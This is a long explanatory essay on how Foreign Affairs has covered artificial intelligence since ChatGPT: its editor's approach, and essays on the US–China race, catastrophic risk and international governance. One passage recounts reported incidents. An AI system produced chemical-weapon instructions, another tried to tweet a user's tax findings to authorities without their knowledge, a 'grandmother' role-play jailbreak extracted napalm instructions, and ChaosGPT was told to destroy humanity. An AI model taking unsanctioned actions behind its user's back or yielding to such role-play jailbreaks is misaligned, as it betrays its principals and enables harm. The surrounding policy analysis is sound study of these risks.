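# Foreign Affairs and artificial intelligence since ChatGPT: essays, authors and ties to the Council on Foreign Relations

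## The magazine, its editor and its AI essays before ChatGPT

Foreign Affairs is the magazine of the Council on Foreign Relations, an American membership organization and think tank with offices in New York and Washington. It covers US foreign policy and world politics, and many of the people who make that policy read it or write for it. In 1947 it published George Kennan's case for containing the Soviet Union, and in 1993 it published Samuel Huntington's "The Clash of Civilizations?" After OpenAI released the chatbot ChatGPT in November 2022, the magazine ran several prominent essays on artificial intelligence. Some authors wrote about AI as a possible catastrophe, others about the international rules it might need or about a contest with China. The magazine had also published essays on AI before ChatGPT, and these are the natural point of comparison.

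The Council started the magazine in September 1922 as a quarterly. It now comes out six times a year in print, and its website adds new essays daily. It usually publishes long arguments, often of three to five thousand words, by outside writers such as serving or former officials, professors and think tank fellows. It has no staff reporters. In the year to June 2026, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *2026 Annual Report* (2026), the authors included the president of Finland, the German chancellor, two former US secretaries of state and the political scientist Henry Farrell, who had co-written an essay on AI for the magazine in 2022.

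Circulation for that year was 222,000, up from 218,000 the year before, and 55 percent of newsstand sales came from outside the United States. The Council on Foreign Relations' *Foreign Affairs Circulation Breaks 160,000* gives an average paid circulation of 160,907 copies per issue in the second half of 2007. The Council's *Annual Report 2025* (2025) puts the magazine's revenue at $12,419,100 in fiscal 2025, up from $12,220,500 in fiscal 2024. That is about 12 percent of the Council's operating revenue, and more than the $10.8 million that members paid in dues. Revenue passed $12 million again in fiscal 2026, which the Council counts as the sixth record year in a row. The Council describes the magazine as editorially independent.

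AI is one of many subjects the magazine covers. In 2025 Michael Froman, the Council's president, listed AI governance among the questions that authors were debating in the magazine, along with Chinese policy, economic statecraft and the wars in Gaza, Sudan and Ukraine. A year later the Council's summary of the magazine's coverage led with the wars in Iran and Ukraine, Greenland, and competition between the United States and China. That list did not include AI by name.

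### The editor and how he chooses

Daniel Kurtz-Phelan has edited Foreign Affairs since January 2021. He was previously its executive editor for three years and served on the Policy Planning Staff, the secretary of state's in-house think tank, according to Network 20/20's *Daniel Kurtz-Phelan*, a short biography for an award he received in 2025. He also wrote *The China Mission* (2018), a history of George Marshall's attempt to mediate in China after the Second World War. In Kuo's *Transcript* (2025), an interview for the China podcast Sinica, he traced his outlook to his first job, as a junior editor at the magazine when the Iraq war dominated foreign policy debate. He has said elsewhere that he still thinks about the argument Americans should have had before that war.

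Kurtz-Phelan gives his fullest account of his method in *Publishing in a Polarized World*, a Council on Foreign Relations podcast interview from May 2024. He first looks for an author with real credibility on a problem, which can come from senior government service, reporting, historical work or a dissertation. His example was a young researcher who knows more than anyone else about migrant caravans from Guatemala. The author must also argue in good faith, and he said he had no interest in a piece that is "just a provocation." Finally, the essay should try to move a debate forward. He complained of writers who spend their time "admiring a problem," by which he meant describing a failure without offering anything better. He said it is easy to list decades of American failures over North Korea's nuclear weapons but much harder to say what a president should have done instead, so his editors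 press authors for an answer. Similarly, they ask scholars with new theories what someone in government should do with them.

These habits probably shape what the magazine prints on AI, whatever the editor thinks of the technology. An author who believes AI could kill millions of people will have to end with something a government can do about it. The preference for credentials helps former officials and established scholars, though his remark about dissertations suggests that younger specialists also have a chance.

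Kurtz-Phelan said that ten or fifteen years earlier he could have guessed the Republican or the Democratic view on most foreign policy questions, but that Donald Trump's effect on his party and a louder left among Democrats had made this much harder. So he tries to cover a range of positions, including the traditional Washington view, calls for restraint from left and right, and arguments between former Trump officials and people from other administrations. When Matt Pottinger, a deputy national security adviser under Trump, and Mike Gallagher, a former Republican congressman, published a hard-line essay on China in spring 2024, he arranged replies for the next issue from veterans of the Obama and Biden administrations and of the intelligence agencies. This fits the magazine's stated principles. In its November/December issue, Foreign Affairs (2025) still promised that it "will tolerate wide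 differences of opinion" and that its articles would represent no consensus.

China has been the main test of that promise. Kaiser Kuo, host of the Sinica podcast, credited Kurtz-Phelan with deliberately bringing in heterodox writers on China. The outline of their conversation, *Foreign Affairs Editor Daniel Kurtz-Phelan on Shifting Views of China*, includes a segment on how to avoid making everything about competition between the United States and China. Any editor who commissions essays on AI faces the same problem.

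Yet Kurtz-Phelan set out no policy on AI in these accounts of his work. The published outline of the Sinica conversation has no entry on AI. In 2024 the Council's interviewer asked him what AI would do to journalism. He expected machines to take over market reports, weather and summaries of annual reports, but thought a 5,000-word argument about the Chinese economy would still need an author and that careful editing might become more valuable. He did not say how much AI coverage he wanted or which dangers he took seriously. AI also came up when he interviewed the Council fellow Sebastian Mallaby in 2026, but his questions there do not establish an editorial policy. Evidence of any change of direction therefore has to come from the essays.

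### Three framings

Essays on AI and foreign policy differ most in the reason they give readers to care, which usually falls into one of three broad categories. The example sentences below are invented.

| Framing | What AI mainly is | Invented example |
|---|---|---|
| Competition | A contest for power between states, above all the United States and China | "If China builds the most capable AI first, the United States will lose its military edge." |
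| Catastrophic risk | A possible cause of mass harm, through misuse, accident or loss of human control | "A small group with a powerful AI model could soon design a virus that kills millions." |
| Governance | Something for which people must design laws, institutions or treaties | "Governments should set up an international agency to inspect the largest AI laboratories." |

One essay can use several of these framings at once. An author might warn of an engineered pandemic, blame the risk on companies hurrying to beat Chinese rivals, and propose a treaty. That essay uses all three framings, and the question is which one is central to its argument. Authors also often bring up a framing in order to attack it. An essay against the idea of an AI race is still about competition, so it matters whether the author accepts or rejects that idea.

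### Two essays from before ChatGPT

Both earlier essays considered here are attacks of that sort. Scharre (2019) criticized the phrase "AI arms race" in *Killer Apps*, which Foreign Affairs published in April 2019 for its May/June issue. Paul Scharre is a defense analyst at the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank. He opened with Vladimir Putin's 2017 prediction that the leading nation in AI would rule the world, and said this view had become common in national capitals. More than a dozen governments had announced national AI programs. China aimed to lead the field by 2030, and the White House and the Pentagon had both just released their own plans.

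Scharre thought these governments had misread the danger. Falling behind in AI is a problem, he argued, but the belief that a race is on is a larger threat. It leads governments to rush systems into service before their rivals do, which makes those systems more likely to be unsafe. Each country then endangers itself as much as its opponents. A journal of Taiwan's defense ministry translated the essay that July. According to its summary, Scharre urged policymakers to build safety in from the start and work with other states to reduce the risk, warning that otherwise no one would win the race.

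Two years later, he developed the military side of the argument in another journal. *Debunking the AI Arms Race Theory* (2021) argues that military competition in AI is dangerous, although it does not meet the formal definition of an arms race. Warfare could become faster and more violent, with less human control, and commanders could find it harder to limit or end a war. States that cut corners on testing could have accidents that cause unintended escalation.

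*Killer Apps* draws on each framing. Its subject is competition, the harm it warns of is a wartime accident, and part of its remedy is cooperation between states. But it considers only a narrow kind of catastrophe. Scharre told readers that there was "no need to fear a robot uprising" and that the real threat would come from humans. His case also assumes that haste does a country more harm than delay, which a hawkish reader could dispute. Someone who believed that China was about to gain a decisive military lead could rationally accept a good deal of risk in testing to prevent it. The disagreement is about how large and lasting a lead in AI would be.

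Political scientists Henry Farrell, Abraham Newman and Jeremy Wallace challenged the same premise from a different angle in *Spirals of Delusion*, published on August 31, 2022, in the magazine's centennial issue. They began by complaining that policy discussions of AI "invariably pit China against the United States." Some pundits predict that China will win because it has more data, and others that America will win because it has better universities and engineers, but both groups assume that the winner will also gain economic and military superiority. Farrell, Newman and Wallace argued that AI would change the two countries themselves more than the competition between them.

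They start from how machine learning works. An algorithm makes a prediction, for example that a viewer will keep watching if shown a certain video. A mathematical measure called an objective function scores the prediction, and the algorithm adjusts and tries again. They argue that governments depend on a similar loop, because they adopt a policy and then have to find out whether it worked. Democracies find out from elections, opposition parties, newspapers and protests, all of which are fallible. Autocrats shut most of those channels and have to rely on substitutes such as domestic intelligence, petitions and discreet surveys. For decades, China's leaders judged local officials by a few numbers, notably economic growth, which the officials often manipulated.

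Farrell and colleagues expected machine learning to make it harder for autocrats to learn what their subjects think, even though it seems to offer a way to find out without letting them vote or speak. If police train a system on past arrests to find likely dissidents, it will direct them to the groups they already distrust, and the new arrests will seem to confirm the pattern. If censors use software to remove complaints from social media, the leadership loses the information in those complaints. The ruler's own beliefs determine what the system looks for, but its findings seem objective to him. Democracies have biased systems too, such as a program Amazon built to automate part of its recruiting, which discriminated against women's résumés. But people in a democracy who find out that an algorithm is biased against them can protest, with some chance of success.

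The three authors therefore disagreed with the historian Yuval Harari and others, who had argued that AI favors tyranny because it lets rulers manipulate people. They answered that the evidence for mass manipulation was weak. Research on YouTube suggested that its algorithm leads people to extreme videos mostly when they are already looking for them. The consulting firm Cambridge Analytica, which many credited with swinging the 2016 US election, seemed to have used standard personality surveys of limited value. Algorithms are not very good even at getting shoppers to choose one of two nearly identical products.

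Their evidence on the other side is weaker than their confidence suggests. Officials in Wuhan hid the first weeks of the coronavirus outbreak from Beijing, and local officials elsewhere moved poor villagers into city apartments to meet antipoverty targets. Both are good examples of a government misled by its own officials' reports. Xi Jinping had advertised the antipoverty campaign as a triumph of big data and AI, so that case has some connection to the technology, but the officials cheated in an old bureaucratic way. The claim that machine learning will make the problem worse is plausible, but it is a forecast.

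The Taiwanese defense ministry's journal also translated this essay, in June 2023. According to the journal's summary, Farrell and colleagues recommended that countries cooperate on international principles for regulating AI. They still expected states to compete. They warned that democracies would have to deal with authoritarian governments caught in an AI-fueled spiral of delusion, which they thought would be harder than winning a technological race.

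Two essays are too few to show how often the magazine took up any theme. They do show that by 2019 the race with China was familiar enough for an author to treat it as the conventional view and argue against it, and that international cooperation on AI was already a respectable recommendation. Fear of losing control of AI was much less prominent. Scharre dismissed it in a sentence. Farrell and colleagues doubted that AI would soon become general at all. They wrote that a system that excels at picking short videos for teenagers does not easily turn into one that can direct weapons, and that carrying lessons from one field to another often takes human engineers. ChatGPT appeared three months later, and the language models that followed it have moved between tasks far more easily than that passage suggested.

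## 2023 and 2024: catastrophe and international rules

Nine months after ChatGPT appeared, Foreign Affairs published two essays on AI, one by Markus Anderljung and Paul Scharre on August 14, 2023, and one by Ian Bremmer and Mustafa Suleyman on August 16. All four expected powerful AI to spread to almost everyone and wanted governments to act before it did. Anderljung and Scharre thought that rules with gaps would still provide useful time, but Bremmer and Suleyman feared that a single gap could undo the rest of the rules.

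### A licensing agency to buy time

In 2019 Scharre told the magazine's readers that they need not fear a robot uprising. He was less sure in *How to Prevent an AI Catastrophe* (2023), which he wrote with Anderljung, a researcher at the Centre for the Governance of AI in Britain. The essay begins with an experiment from April 2023, in which academics at Carnegie Mellon University connected an AI system to a hypothetical laboratory and told it to "synthesize ibuprofen." The system worked out the steps laboratory machines would need to take to make the painkiller. It also produced instructions for a First World War chemical weapon and a date-rape drug. It nearly did the same for the nerve gas sarin, but stopped after a web search turned up the compound's history. This did little to reassure the researchers, because a user could get around the search by changing the terms.

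The laboratory was hypothetical, so nobody made anything, and a poisoner needs more than a recipe. Another of their examples is similarly limited. In a March 2022 experiment, an AI system gave a team of chemists a list of 40,000 poisonous compounds, many of them new, in six hours. It predicted that some would be more toxic than any known chemical weapon, but predicting a compound's toxicity falls far short of producing a usable weapon. These cases are better evidence that AI lowers the skill an attacker needs than that an attack is close. Anderljung and Scharre mostly rely on the first claim. They say that only trained professionals can now make biological and chemical weapons, and that a future terrorist might need little more than an internet connection.

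Anderljung and Scharre also worried that developers could not reliably control their own systems. In one example, an AI system assigned to find tax fraud tried to tweet its findings to the tax authorities without its user's knowledge. In another, a user got instructions for making napalm from ChatGPT by asking it to play a grandmother who used to tell bedtime stories about how to make it. An anonymous tester told a bot named ChaosGPT to destroy humanity, but it got no further than reading about the largest nuclear bomb ever built and tweeting its plans. Anderljung and Scharre said it was unclear whether models would try to deceive their operators, but thought the mere possibility was reason for concern.

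Their main forecast was that dangerous abilities would spread whatever governments did. Thieves could steal a model, or an insider could leak one that regulators had banned. The United States and two allies, Japan and the Netherlands, were the only suppliers of the equipment needed to make advanced AI chips, but rival countries were developing their own. Computing was getting cheaper, and engineers kept finding ways to train models with less of it. So even if a government controlled the most expensive models, equally capable ones would later be cheap enough to escape its control.

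Anderljung and Scharre proposed several kinds of regulation that could delay this. Governments should make clear when developers are liable for harm and keep a registry of who owns advanced chips. Washington should also license frontier models, through a new body in the Commerce or Energy Department. A developer would assess the risks and report them before training a model, so that the regulator could demand changes such as better protection against theft. After training, the developer would test the model for dangerous abilities and for whether people could control it. The regulator would then do its own examination, with outside teams looking for flaws. It could approve the model for wide release, allow release with safeguards, or forbid it. Anderljung and Scharre expected most frontier models to need safeguards.

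The agency could also withdraw a model that turned out to be more dangerous than expected. That works if the developer runs the model on its own computers, but nobody can recall an open-weight model once people have downloaded it. The decision before release therefore matters far more for open-weight models, a difference Anderljung and Scharre do not discuss. They admit that strict rules could slow development and favor large companies. In response, they propose giving responsible researchers access to advanced chips, and they point out that drug companies and the nuclear power industry have made great progress under regulation.

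Society would have to use the delay to build defenses. Companies that make DNA to order should refuse to send dangerous sequences to unauthorized customers, and officials might have to monitor sewage and airports for new pathogens. Some defenses would depend on AI. A DNA company might need AI to recognize a pathogen that does not yet exist, and security firms might need it to find and patch software flaws before attackers exploit them. Anderljung and Scharre called the prospect of relying on AI for defense frightening, because it would give influence to AI systems and their makers, and attackers already had many ways to manipulate such systems.

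They did not estimate how long the delay would last, although their plan depends on it. A system for detecting new diseases might be built in five years, but not in six months. Bremmer and Suleyman expected free versions of leading models to appear two or three years after the originals, but by late 2026 the best open-weight models were only some months behind the best closed ones. This shorter gap leaves less time to build defenses and makes them more urgent.

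### Companies at the negotiating table

Bremmer and Suleyman (2023) argued in *The AI Power Paradox* that AI was changing who holds power as well as creating new dangers. Bremmer runs the political risk consultancy Eurasia Group, and Suleyman co-founded the AI laboratory DeepMind and in 2023 was running another AI company, Inflection. In their account, a handful of companies decided what the leading models could do and who could use them, and outside China those companies were not part of the state. They called this a "technopolar" order, in which technology companies hold the kind of power that once belonged only to governments. The title's paradox is that AI improves so quickly that the problems it creates for governments keep getting harder to solve.

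They did not expect governments to slow the technology down. Washington and Beijing each thought that losing the lead was a greater danger than anything AI might do to society, so each would see a pause as unilateral disarmament. European laws on earlier digital technology had taken a decade or more. They concluded that private businesses would largely determine the course of AI for at least the next few years, whatever policymakers did. But they also say that the United States had successfully restricted China's supply of advanced chips, which weakens their conclusion a little because it shows that a government can still control something every AI company needs.

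They wanted governance to follow five principles:

- **Precautionary:** prevent the worst harms before they happen, and make developers prove that their systems are reasonably safe.
- **Agile:** revise the rules as the technology changes.
- **Inclusive:** bring companies into summits and have them sign agreements, along with scientists, trade unions and others, while states keep the final veto.
- **Impermeable:** cover every country and the whole supply chain, and make it easy to join and costly to leave.
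- **Targeted:** use different tools for different risks.

The inclusive principle would have given companies such as Suleyman's a formal role in diplomacy. Bremmer and Suleyman acknowledged the danger of regulatory capture, in which an industry shapes the rules to suit itself, but the only specific protection they offered against it was the states' veto.

They called their approach "technoprudentialism," after the way financial regulators try to protect the whole banking system without stopping growth. They proposed at least three institutions, each with a precedent.

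| Task | Existing model | Version for AI |
|---|---|---|
| Establish the facts | The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, which assesses climate science for governments | An independent scientific body that regularly assesses AI and its risks |
| Prevent an arms race | Arms control, with its monitoring and verification | Limits for the United States and China that a third party helps police, with possible checks on chips and data centers |
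| Respond to crises | The Financial Stability Board, where central banks, finance ministries and regulators coordinate | A Geotechnology Stability Board with the authority to take down dangerous models or have national authorities do it |

The precedents fit AI unevenly. Bremmer and Suleyman wanted agility, but the climate panel takes years to produce each round of major reports. The Financial Stability Board has no legal power over its members, whereas its AI counterpart would need the authority to remove a model from the internet. Arms control is an odd choice because Bremmer and Suleyman call the nuclear comparison out of date, but they would apply its methods mainly to chips and data centers, which inspectors can find and count more easily than software.

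### Can the rules have gaps?

Impermeability is the hardest of the five principles to meet. Bremmer and Suleyman wrote that because AI spreads so easily, "its governance can have no gaps." They contrasted AI with climate change, where one country's emissions cuts still help even if another country cheats. They argued that a single dangerous AI model could cause untold damage, so the system would be only as good as its worst-governed country or company.

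Most of the harms on their list, including job losses, discrimination and government surveillance, do not work like that. A country that forbids employers to use a biased hiring program protects its job applicants even if its neighbors do nothing. The argument is much stronger for a model that could help anyone make a pandemic virus, because one copy of the model might be enough and the virus would cross borders.

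Even then, partial rules can reduce the danger. Suppose, with invented numbers, that ten developers each have a 2 percent chance of releasing a catastrophic model in a given year. If the risks are independent, the chance that at least one does is about 18 percent. Rules that make eight of the developers completely safe would cut it to about 4 percent. Bremmer and Suleyman could reply that reckless work would move to the two developers outside the rules. That could well happen, but each would have to become nearly five times as dangerous to cancel the benefit.

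The history of arms control also suggests that flawed rules can help. The article *Security Governance Challenge of Emerging Technology* cites the treaty against biological weapons. The Soviet Union violated it on a large scale, but only Syria had recently claimed to have such weapons, and scientists could not admit to working on them. New America's *Power and Governance in the Age of AI* makes a similar case for AI. It recommends global agreements where states already agree and closer cooperation among open societies, to create several chances to step in before a catastrophe.

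Bremmer and Suleyman's own plan allows for the possibility that some dangerous models will escape control. They asked for rules "as impermeable as possible," not perfect ones, and the Geotechnology Stability Board would have little to do if no dangerous model ever got out. Their claim is best read as a warning about the few AI abilities that could cause a catastrophe even if only one copy of a model escaped. Applied to AI rules in general, it could discourage a government from passing a useful law simply because other governments had not.

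### Reactions to the essay

The journalist Robert Wright found the essay both terrifying and encouraging. In *AI enlightenment is dawning*, an issue of his Nonzero newsletter, he took the essay's publication in Foreign Affairs as a sign that the upper levels of the American foreign policy establishment were starting to take AI seriously. He called the magazine the closest thing to an official journal of "the Blob," a mocking name for that establishment. He also thought it helped that Bremmer was well known in foreign policy and Suleyman in technology.

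Wright's main complaint was that they had not followed their argument far enough. They hoped that the United States and China could cooperate on AI while remaining rivals elsewhere. If the danger is so great and the rules must be watertight, Wright asked, why not make a much broader détente the first aim of both countries? This is a good question because a government that believed in the "no gaps" principle would have to give up a great deal to bring China in. Wright's reading of the establishment is less well supported, since one essay in a magazine that promises to print disagreement cannot show what its readers think. Bremmer had some evidence, though it came from his own meetings. In GZERO Media's *Can we govern AI before it's too late?*, he wrote that no world leader he met a year earlier had brought up AI, and now all of them did.

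A letter in the magazine accused Bremmer and Suleyman of ignoring earlier work on AI policy. The charge is partly fair. They discussed the European Union's AI Act, Britain's voluntary approach and the G-7's new talks on AI, but they wanted to start "from scratch" and did not mention the AI principles that the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, adopted in 2019 or the recommendation on AI ethics that UNESCO's members adopted in 2021. Bremmer and Suleyman (2023) restated their five principles that December in *Building Blocks for AI Governance*, an article for the International Monetary Fund's magazine, but did not respond to the letter there.

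### Would regulation help China?

Anyone who proposed strict American rules faced the objection that China would gain from them. Helen Toner, Jenny Xiao and Jeffrey Ding had tried to answer it in *The Illusion of China's AI Prowess*, published on June 2, 2023, two months before the August essays. They quoted OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, who had warned the Senate that regulation might slow American industry and let China move faster. They thought such fears were overblown. Chinese AI researchers had told them that China's large language models were at least two or three years behind the best American ones.

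Toner and her co-authors cited several kinds of evidence. The Chinese model WuDao 2.0 had attracted attention because it had ten times as many parameters (the numbers that determine how a model processes information) as OpenAI's GPT-3, but it combined several models, which inflated the count. Baidu launched its chatbot, Ernie Bot, with prerecorded examples, and reviewers later found that it made mistakes in simple mathematics. They identified 17 Chinese language models that used chips from the American company Nvidia and only three that used Chinese-made chips. Censorship was another burden. One Chinese executive joked to Xiao that the country's models could not even count to ten, because eight and nine might suggest 1989, the year of the Tiananmen Square protests.

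They concluded that Congress could regulate from a position of strength, and compared fear of China to the imaginary "missile gap" of the Cold War. Their evidence was good for mid-2023, but the American lead did not last. A later Hoover Institution essay, which argues against tighter rules, describes the Chinese company DeepSeek's language model as a rival to American ones. This weakens the claim that the United States had years to spare, but it does not show that American safety rules would have helped China catch up, since China caught up without them.

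Henry Kissinger, the former secretary of state, and the Harvard political scientist Graham Allison wanted direct talks with China. Their essay, *The Path to AI Arms Control*, appeared on October 13, 2023, about six weeks before Kissinger died. Kissinger and Allison (2023) argued that the United States and the Soviet Union had found shared interests, such as preventing accidents and the spread of nuclear weapons, even while preparing to destroy each other.

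Kissinger and Allison also said that AI differed from nuclear weapons in three ways. Private companies led its development, inspectors could not easily count or observe it, and it advanced too fast for negotiations that took decades. They rejected proposals for a pause, a ban or control by a global body, because no great power had ever given up a technology that it feared a rival would use to threaten its survival. They recalled that the United States had offered in 1946 to hand its atomic weapons to an international authority, and the Soviet Union had refused. They wanted President Biden and Xi Jinping to discuss AI privately around a summit in San Francisco that November, with a group of scientists from both countries to advise them. In the United States, they wanted a national commission to propose mandatory safeguards, including tests for extreme risks before a company released a model.

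In the long run, they hoped for an agency like the International Atomic Energy Agency. This is hard to reconcile with their dismissal of a global body, though an agency can inspect a technology without owning or controlling it. The Strategist's *AI, arms control and the new cold war* raised a more immediate difficulty. Washington would be asking Beijing to help stop the spread of dangerous AI while using export controls to keep advanced chips from China. China might reasonably suspect that the real aim was to hold it back.

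Alondra Nelson objected to the focus on catastrophe. She had led work on the Biden White House's Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights, which Toner, Xiao and Ding had wanted Congress to turn into enforceable law. On January 12, 2024, the magazine published Nelson (2024), *The Right Way to Regulate AI*, subtitled "Focus on Its Possibilities, Not Its Perils." Like the others, she favored regulation, but by early 2024 the magazine's authors were also disagreeing about its purpose.

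### What became of the proposals

Scientific assessment and diplomacy made the most progress. Britain held an AI safety summit in November 2023. *The UK AI Safety Summit Opened a New Chapter in AI Diplomacy* (Cuéllar 2023) called it a major breakthrough, although it came nowhere near solving every problem. The summit led to an international scientific report on AI safety, and in 2025 the United Nations created its own scientific panel. Sixteen companies signed voluntary safety commitments at the next summit, in Seoul in May 2024. Biden and Xi agreed in November 2023 to hold talks on AI, and their officials met in Geneva the following May. In November 2024, the two leaders said that humans should keep control of decisions to use nuclear weapons. The idea of talks has outlasted Biden's presidency, and McGuire takes it up for the Council in *How Trump Should Approach AI Talks With China*. There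 is still no Geotechnology Stability Board or AI counterpart to the International Atomic Energy Agency.

Licensing did worse. In October 2023 Biden ordered companies to report safety tests of their most powerful models, a much weaker requirement than a license. President Trump rescinded the order in 2025, and Vice President JD Vance challenged foreign governments seeking to regulate American AI firms, according to Tech Policy Press' *A Conversation with Dr. Alondra Nelson on AI and Democracy*. Bremmer and Suleyman had written in December 2023 that American regulation was "a question of when, not if." Three years later several states had passed laws on frontier models, but Congress had not. The mood had changed outside the United States too. In the Centre for Media, Technology and Democracy's *When Did Common Sense AI Policy Become Radical?* (2026), a member of Canada's task force on AI strategy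 recalled that only four of its thirty members focused on safety and the rest were there to talk about growth.

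## 2025 and 2026: competing accounts of the AI race

Soon after Donald Trump returned to office in January 2025, he signed an executive order to "sustain and enhance America's global AI dominance." That July his administration titled its AI plan "Winning the AI Race." People who describe AI development as a race often assume that the goal is artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do most intellectual work at least as well as people, and that whoever builds it first will stay ahead. Several authors in Foreign Affairs disputed one or both assumptions in 2025 and 2026.

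*America Is Winning the Race for Global AI Primacy—for Now* accepted the idea of a race and urged Trump to stay ahead of China by building on Biden's work. Michael Horowitz and Radha Iyengar Plumb, two former Pentagon officials, criticized the American view of the contest in *What America Gets Wrong About the AI Race* (2025). So did Colin Kahl, another former Pentagon official, and Jim Mitre in *The Real AI Race* (2025). In a summary of that essay, *Winning the AI Race is More Complicated Than You Think*, Kahl and Mitre call the idea of a sprint to AGI "dangerously incomplete." They count at least five races with China, most of which a country could lose even if it built the best model. These include races to innovate, to bring AI into national security agencies, to bring it into the economy and to shape the technology the rest of the world uses.

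Kahl went further in *The Myth of the AI Race* (January 12, 2026), rejecting the idea that the race has a single finish line and a single victor. He still thought the United States had a large advantage in computing power, estimating that American companies controlled about 70 percent of the world's AI computing and Chinese companies about 10 percent. This advantage lets American firms train larger models and serve more customers.

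Ben Buchanan, who crafted the Biden administration's AI strategy, was less confident. In *The AI Grand Bargain*, Buchanan and Collins (2025) warned that the American way of developing AI was reaching its limits and that this could erode or even end the country's dominance. They wanted a new bargain between technology companies and the government. The essay, subtitled "What America Needs to Win the Innovation Race," appeared within about three months of another in the magazine that argued the race was a myth.

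### Planning for eight futures

Jake Sullivan, who was Biden's national security adviser, and Tal Feldman, a Yale law student who had built AI systems for the government, thought such disagreements often came from unstated forecasts. Sullivan and Feldman (2026), in *Geopolitics in the Age of Artificial Intelligence*, published on January 27, asked readers to answer three questions before choosing a policy:

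- **How far will AI go?** It may become superintelligence, which far outpaces humans and can improve itself. Or it may stay "bounded and jagged," excellent at tasks such as mathematics and coding but weaker at judgment, and reach a limit for a long period.
- **How easily can a rival catch up?** Copying is easy if a rival can steal a model or train its own on the outputs of a better one, a method called distillation. It is hard if leading models also depend on scarce chips, data and expertise.
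- **Is China racing?** Beijing may be trying to build the best models, or it may prefer to put existing AI to use and copy American breakthroughs later.

Two possible answers to each question give eight worlds.

| World | Superintelligence possible? | Catching up | China racing? | Main advice to Washington |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One | Yes | Hard | Yes | Mobilize to get there first, and seek restraint with China |
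| Two | Yes | Hard | No | Protect the lead, and slow down where safety requires it |
| Three | Yes | Easy | Yes | Build defenses against AI-enabled attacks |
| Four | Yes | Easy | No | Use a brief lead to strengthen defenses, and invest in robotics |
| Five | No | Hard | Yes | Fund long-term industrial policy and early adoption |
| Six | No | Hard | No | Focus on safety and widely shared prosperity |
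| Seven | No | Easy | Yes | Spread American systems abroad quickly |
| Eight | No | Easy | No | Make American and allied systems the global default |

In World One, the most dangerous for the United States, the first country to reach superintelligence might gain a lasting advantage, and China is trying to get there first. Sullivan and Feldman say that Washington might have to consider a new Manhattan Project, with public money, military secrecy and perhaps expanded use of the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law that gives presidents broad authority over industry. The government would have to choose between a single project, which is easier to guard, and several competing laboratories, which might be faster. It would also tighten export controls on chips and chipmaking machines as far as it could enforce them, and protect models and data centers from theft and sabotage.

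At the same time, Washington would talk to Beijing, because neither government wants to lose control of a superintelligence. The two might agree to limit development until safety systems caught up. Sullivan and Feldman admit that such an agreement would be fragile, because each side would distrust the other, struggle to verify compliance and be tempted to race ahead. Their other advice would make it more fragile still, because a Chinese government that saw the United States start a secret crash program would have little reason to trust an offer of mutual restraint. If the United States did build a superintelligence first, it would have to decide whether to stop others from following, and Sullivan and Feldman do not say how it could.

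They suggest that officials pick the world they think most likely, test each policy against it, and then check how badly the policy would fail in the others. Intelligence agencies would watch for signs that the odds were changing. The method doesn't specify those odds, so two officials could use it and still reach opposite conclusions, though they would at least know which forecast they disagreed about.

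The three questions leave out whether superintelligence would be safe. Someone who fears catastrophe would start with that question, since winning World One does no good if the winner cannot control what it has built. Sullivan and Feldman discuss loss of control in several worlds and say that a later version of the matrix might distinguish beneficial from dangerous superintelligence. Elbaum and Panter's December 2024 essay for the magazine, *AI Weapons and the Dangerous Illusion of Human Control*, had also raised the issue of control, but its subject was weapons.

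### The trilemma and the "singularity delusion"

Sebastian Elbaum and Sebastian Mallaby, colleagues at the Council, published *The AI Trilemma* on February 13, 2026. As Mallaby later summarized it, American policymakers want to stay ahead of China, calm an anxious public and sustain innovation, but these aims partly conflict. For example, the country needs data centers for growth and competition with China, but many voters hate them.

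Daniel Kurtz-Phelan, the magazine's editor, interviewed Mallaby on June 24, and the Council posted the interview as *The AI Trilemma + Open-Weight Proliferation + the "Singularity Delusion"*. Mallaby wanted a federal agency with the power to test frontier models before release, as the Food and Drug Administration tests medicines, and to block dangerous ones. He also suggested wage insurance, lower taxes on labor relative to capital, and accounts that would give young Americans shares in AI companies. He did not expect huge job losses, but he pointed out that Chinese imports had turned much of the country against free trade even though they had cost about two million American jobs over twelve years, a small share of the workforce.

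Compulsory testing would slow some releases, which seems to put Mallaby on one side of his own trilemma. He can accept the delay because he doubts that the first country to reach the frontier wins. The opposing argument is that a sufficiently capable model will write its successor, and so on, until nobody else can catch up. In an essay with Elbaum, Mallaby called this the "singularity delusion." He told Kurtz-Phelan that companies and armies will take time to adopt even a brilliant model. They will argue about who is liable for its mistakes and whether customers have agreed to share their data, and they will need data centers and electricity to run it. In China, he had been impressed by AI cameras that inspect the trains between Shanghai and Beijing, and by sensors that let a city pay its upstream neighbor for cleaner water.

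These obstacles are a good reason to doubt that AI will transform an economy overnight. They matter less for AI research, because a laboratory can use its own model to build the next one without waiting for customers to adopt it. They also offer little protection against attacks, because criminals do not need a legal department's approval to use a model. Mallaby himself feared that Mythos, a model from the American company Anthropic, could make the whole internet unstable if criminals got hold of it.

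Kurtz-Phelan's questions were mostly about power and policy. He began by asking what "AI competition" means, then asked for the best argument that AGI is the right goal. When Mallaby answered cautiously, Kurtz-Phelan reminded him that Mallaby had been more skeptical in print. He also asked why the founders of AI companies had warned of human extinction and still hurried ahead. Mallaby answered that no single company could now make the world safer by stopping, because its rivals would continue.

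The editor was struck by how much science fiction and video games had shaped the AI project, although he called this "not especially on topic for a Foreign Affairs podcast." He later said that safety risks were becoming "front of mind," and distinguished cyberattacks from "some of the more outlandish" dangers in science-fiction scenarios. This suggests that he took some risks more seriously than others, but interviewers often voice doubts to get better answers, and he gave Mallaby plenty of time to describe a disaster. He also asked whether governments would need something like the Cuban missile crisis before they acted.

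### Chips for a non-proliferation deal

Kurtz-Phelan also put Sullivan's defense of export controls to Mallaby. Nvidia, which designs many of the most advanced AI chips, says that selling them to China keeps Chinese companies dependent on American technology. In Kurtz-Phelan's summary, Sullivan answers that Xi Jinping had set out to make China self-sufficient in chips long before the controls, so China will build its own industry whatever Washington does. In the meantime, by Sullivan's argument, the controls keep Chinese companies from getting some of the best chips and leave them a couple of years behind.

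Chinese laboratories seem short of computing power. According to Brookings' *Competing AI strategies for the US and China*, Alibaba plans to invest more than $53 billion in AI over three years, while Microsoft spent about $80 billion on AI infrastructure and equipment in 2025 alone. Brookings attributes the difference only partly to export controls and also cites limited capital.

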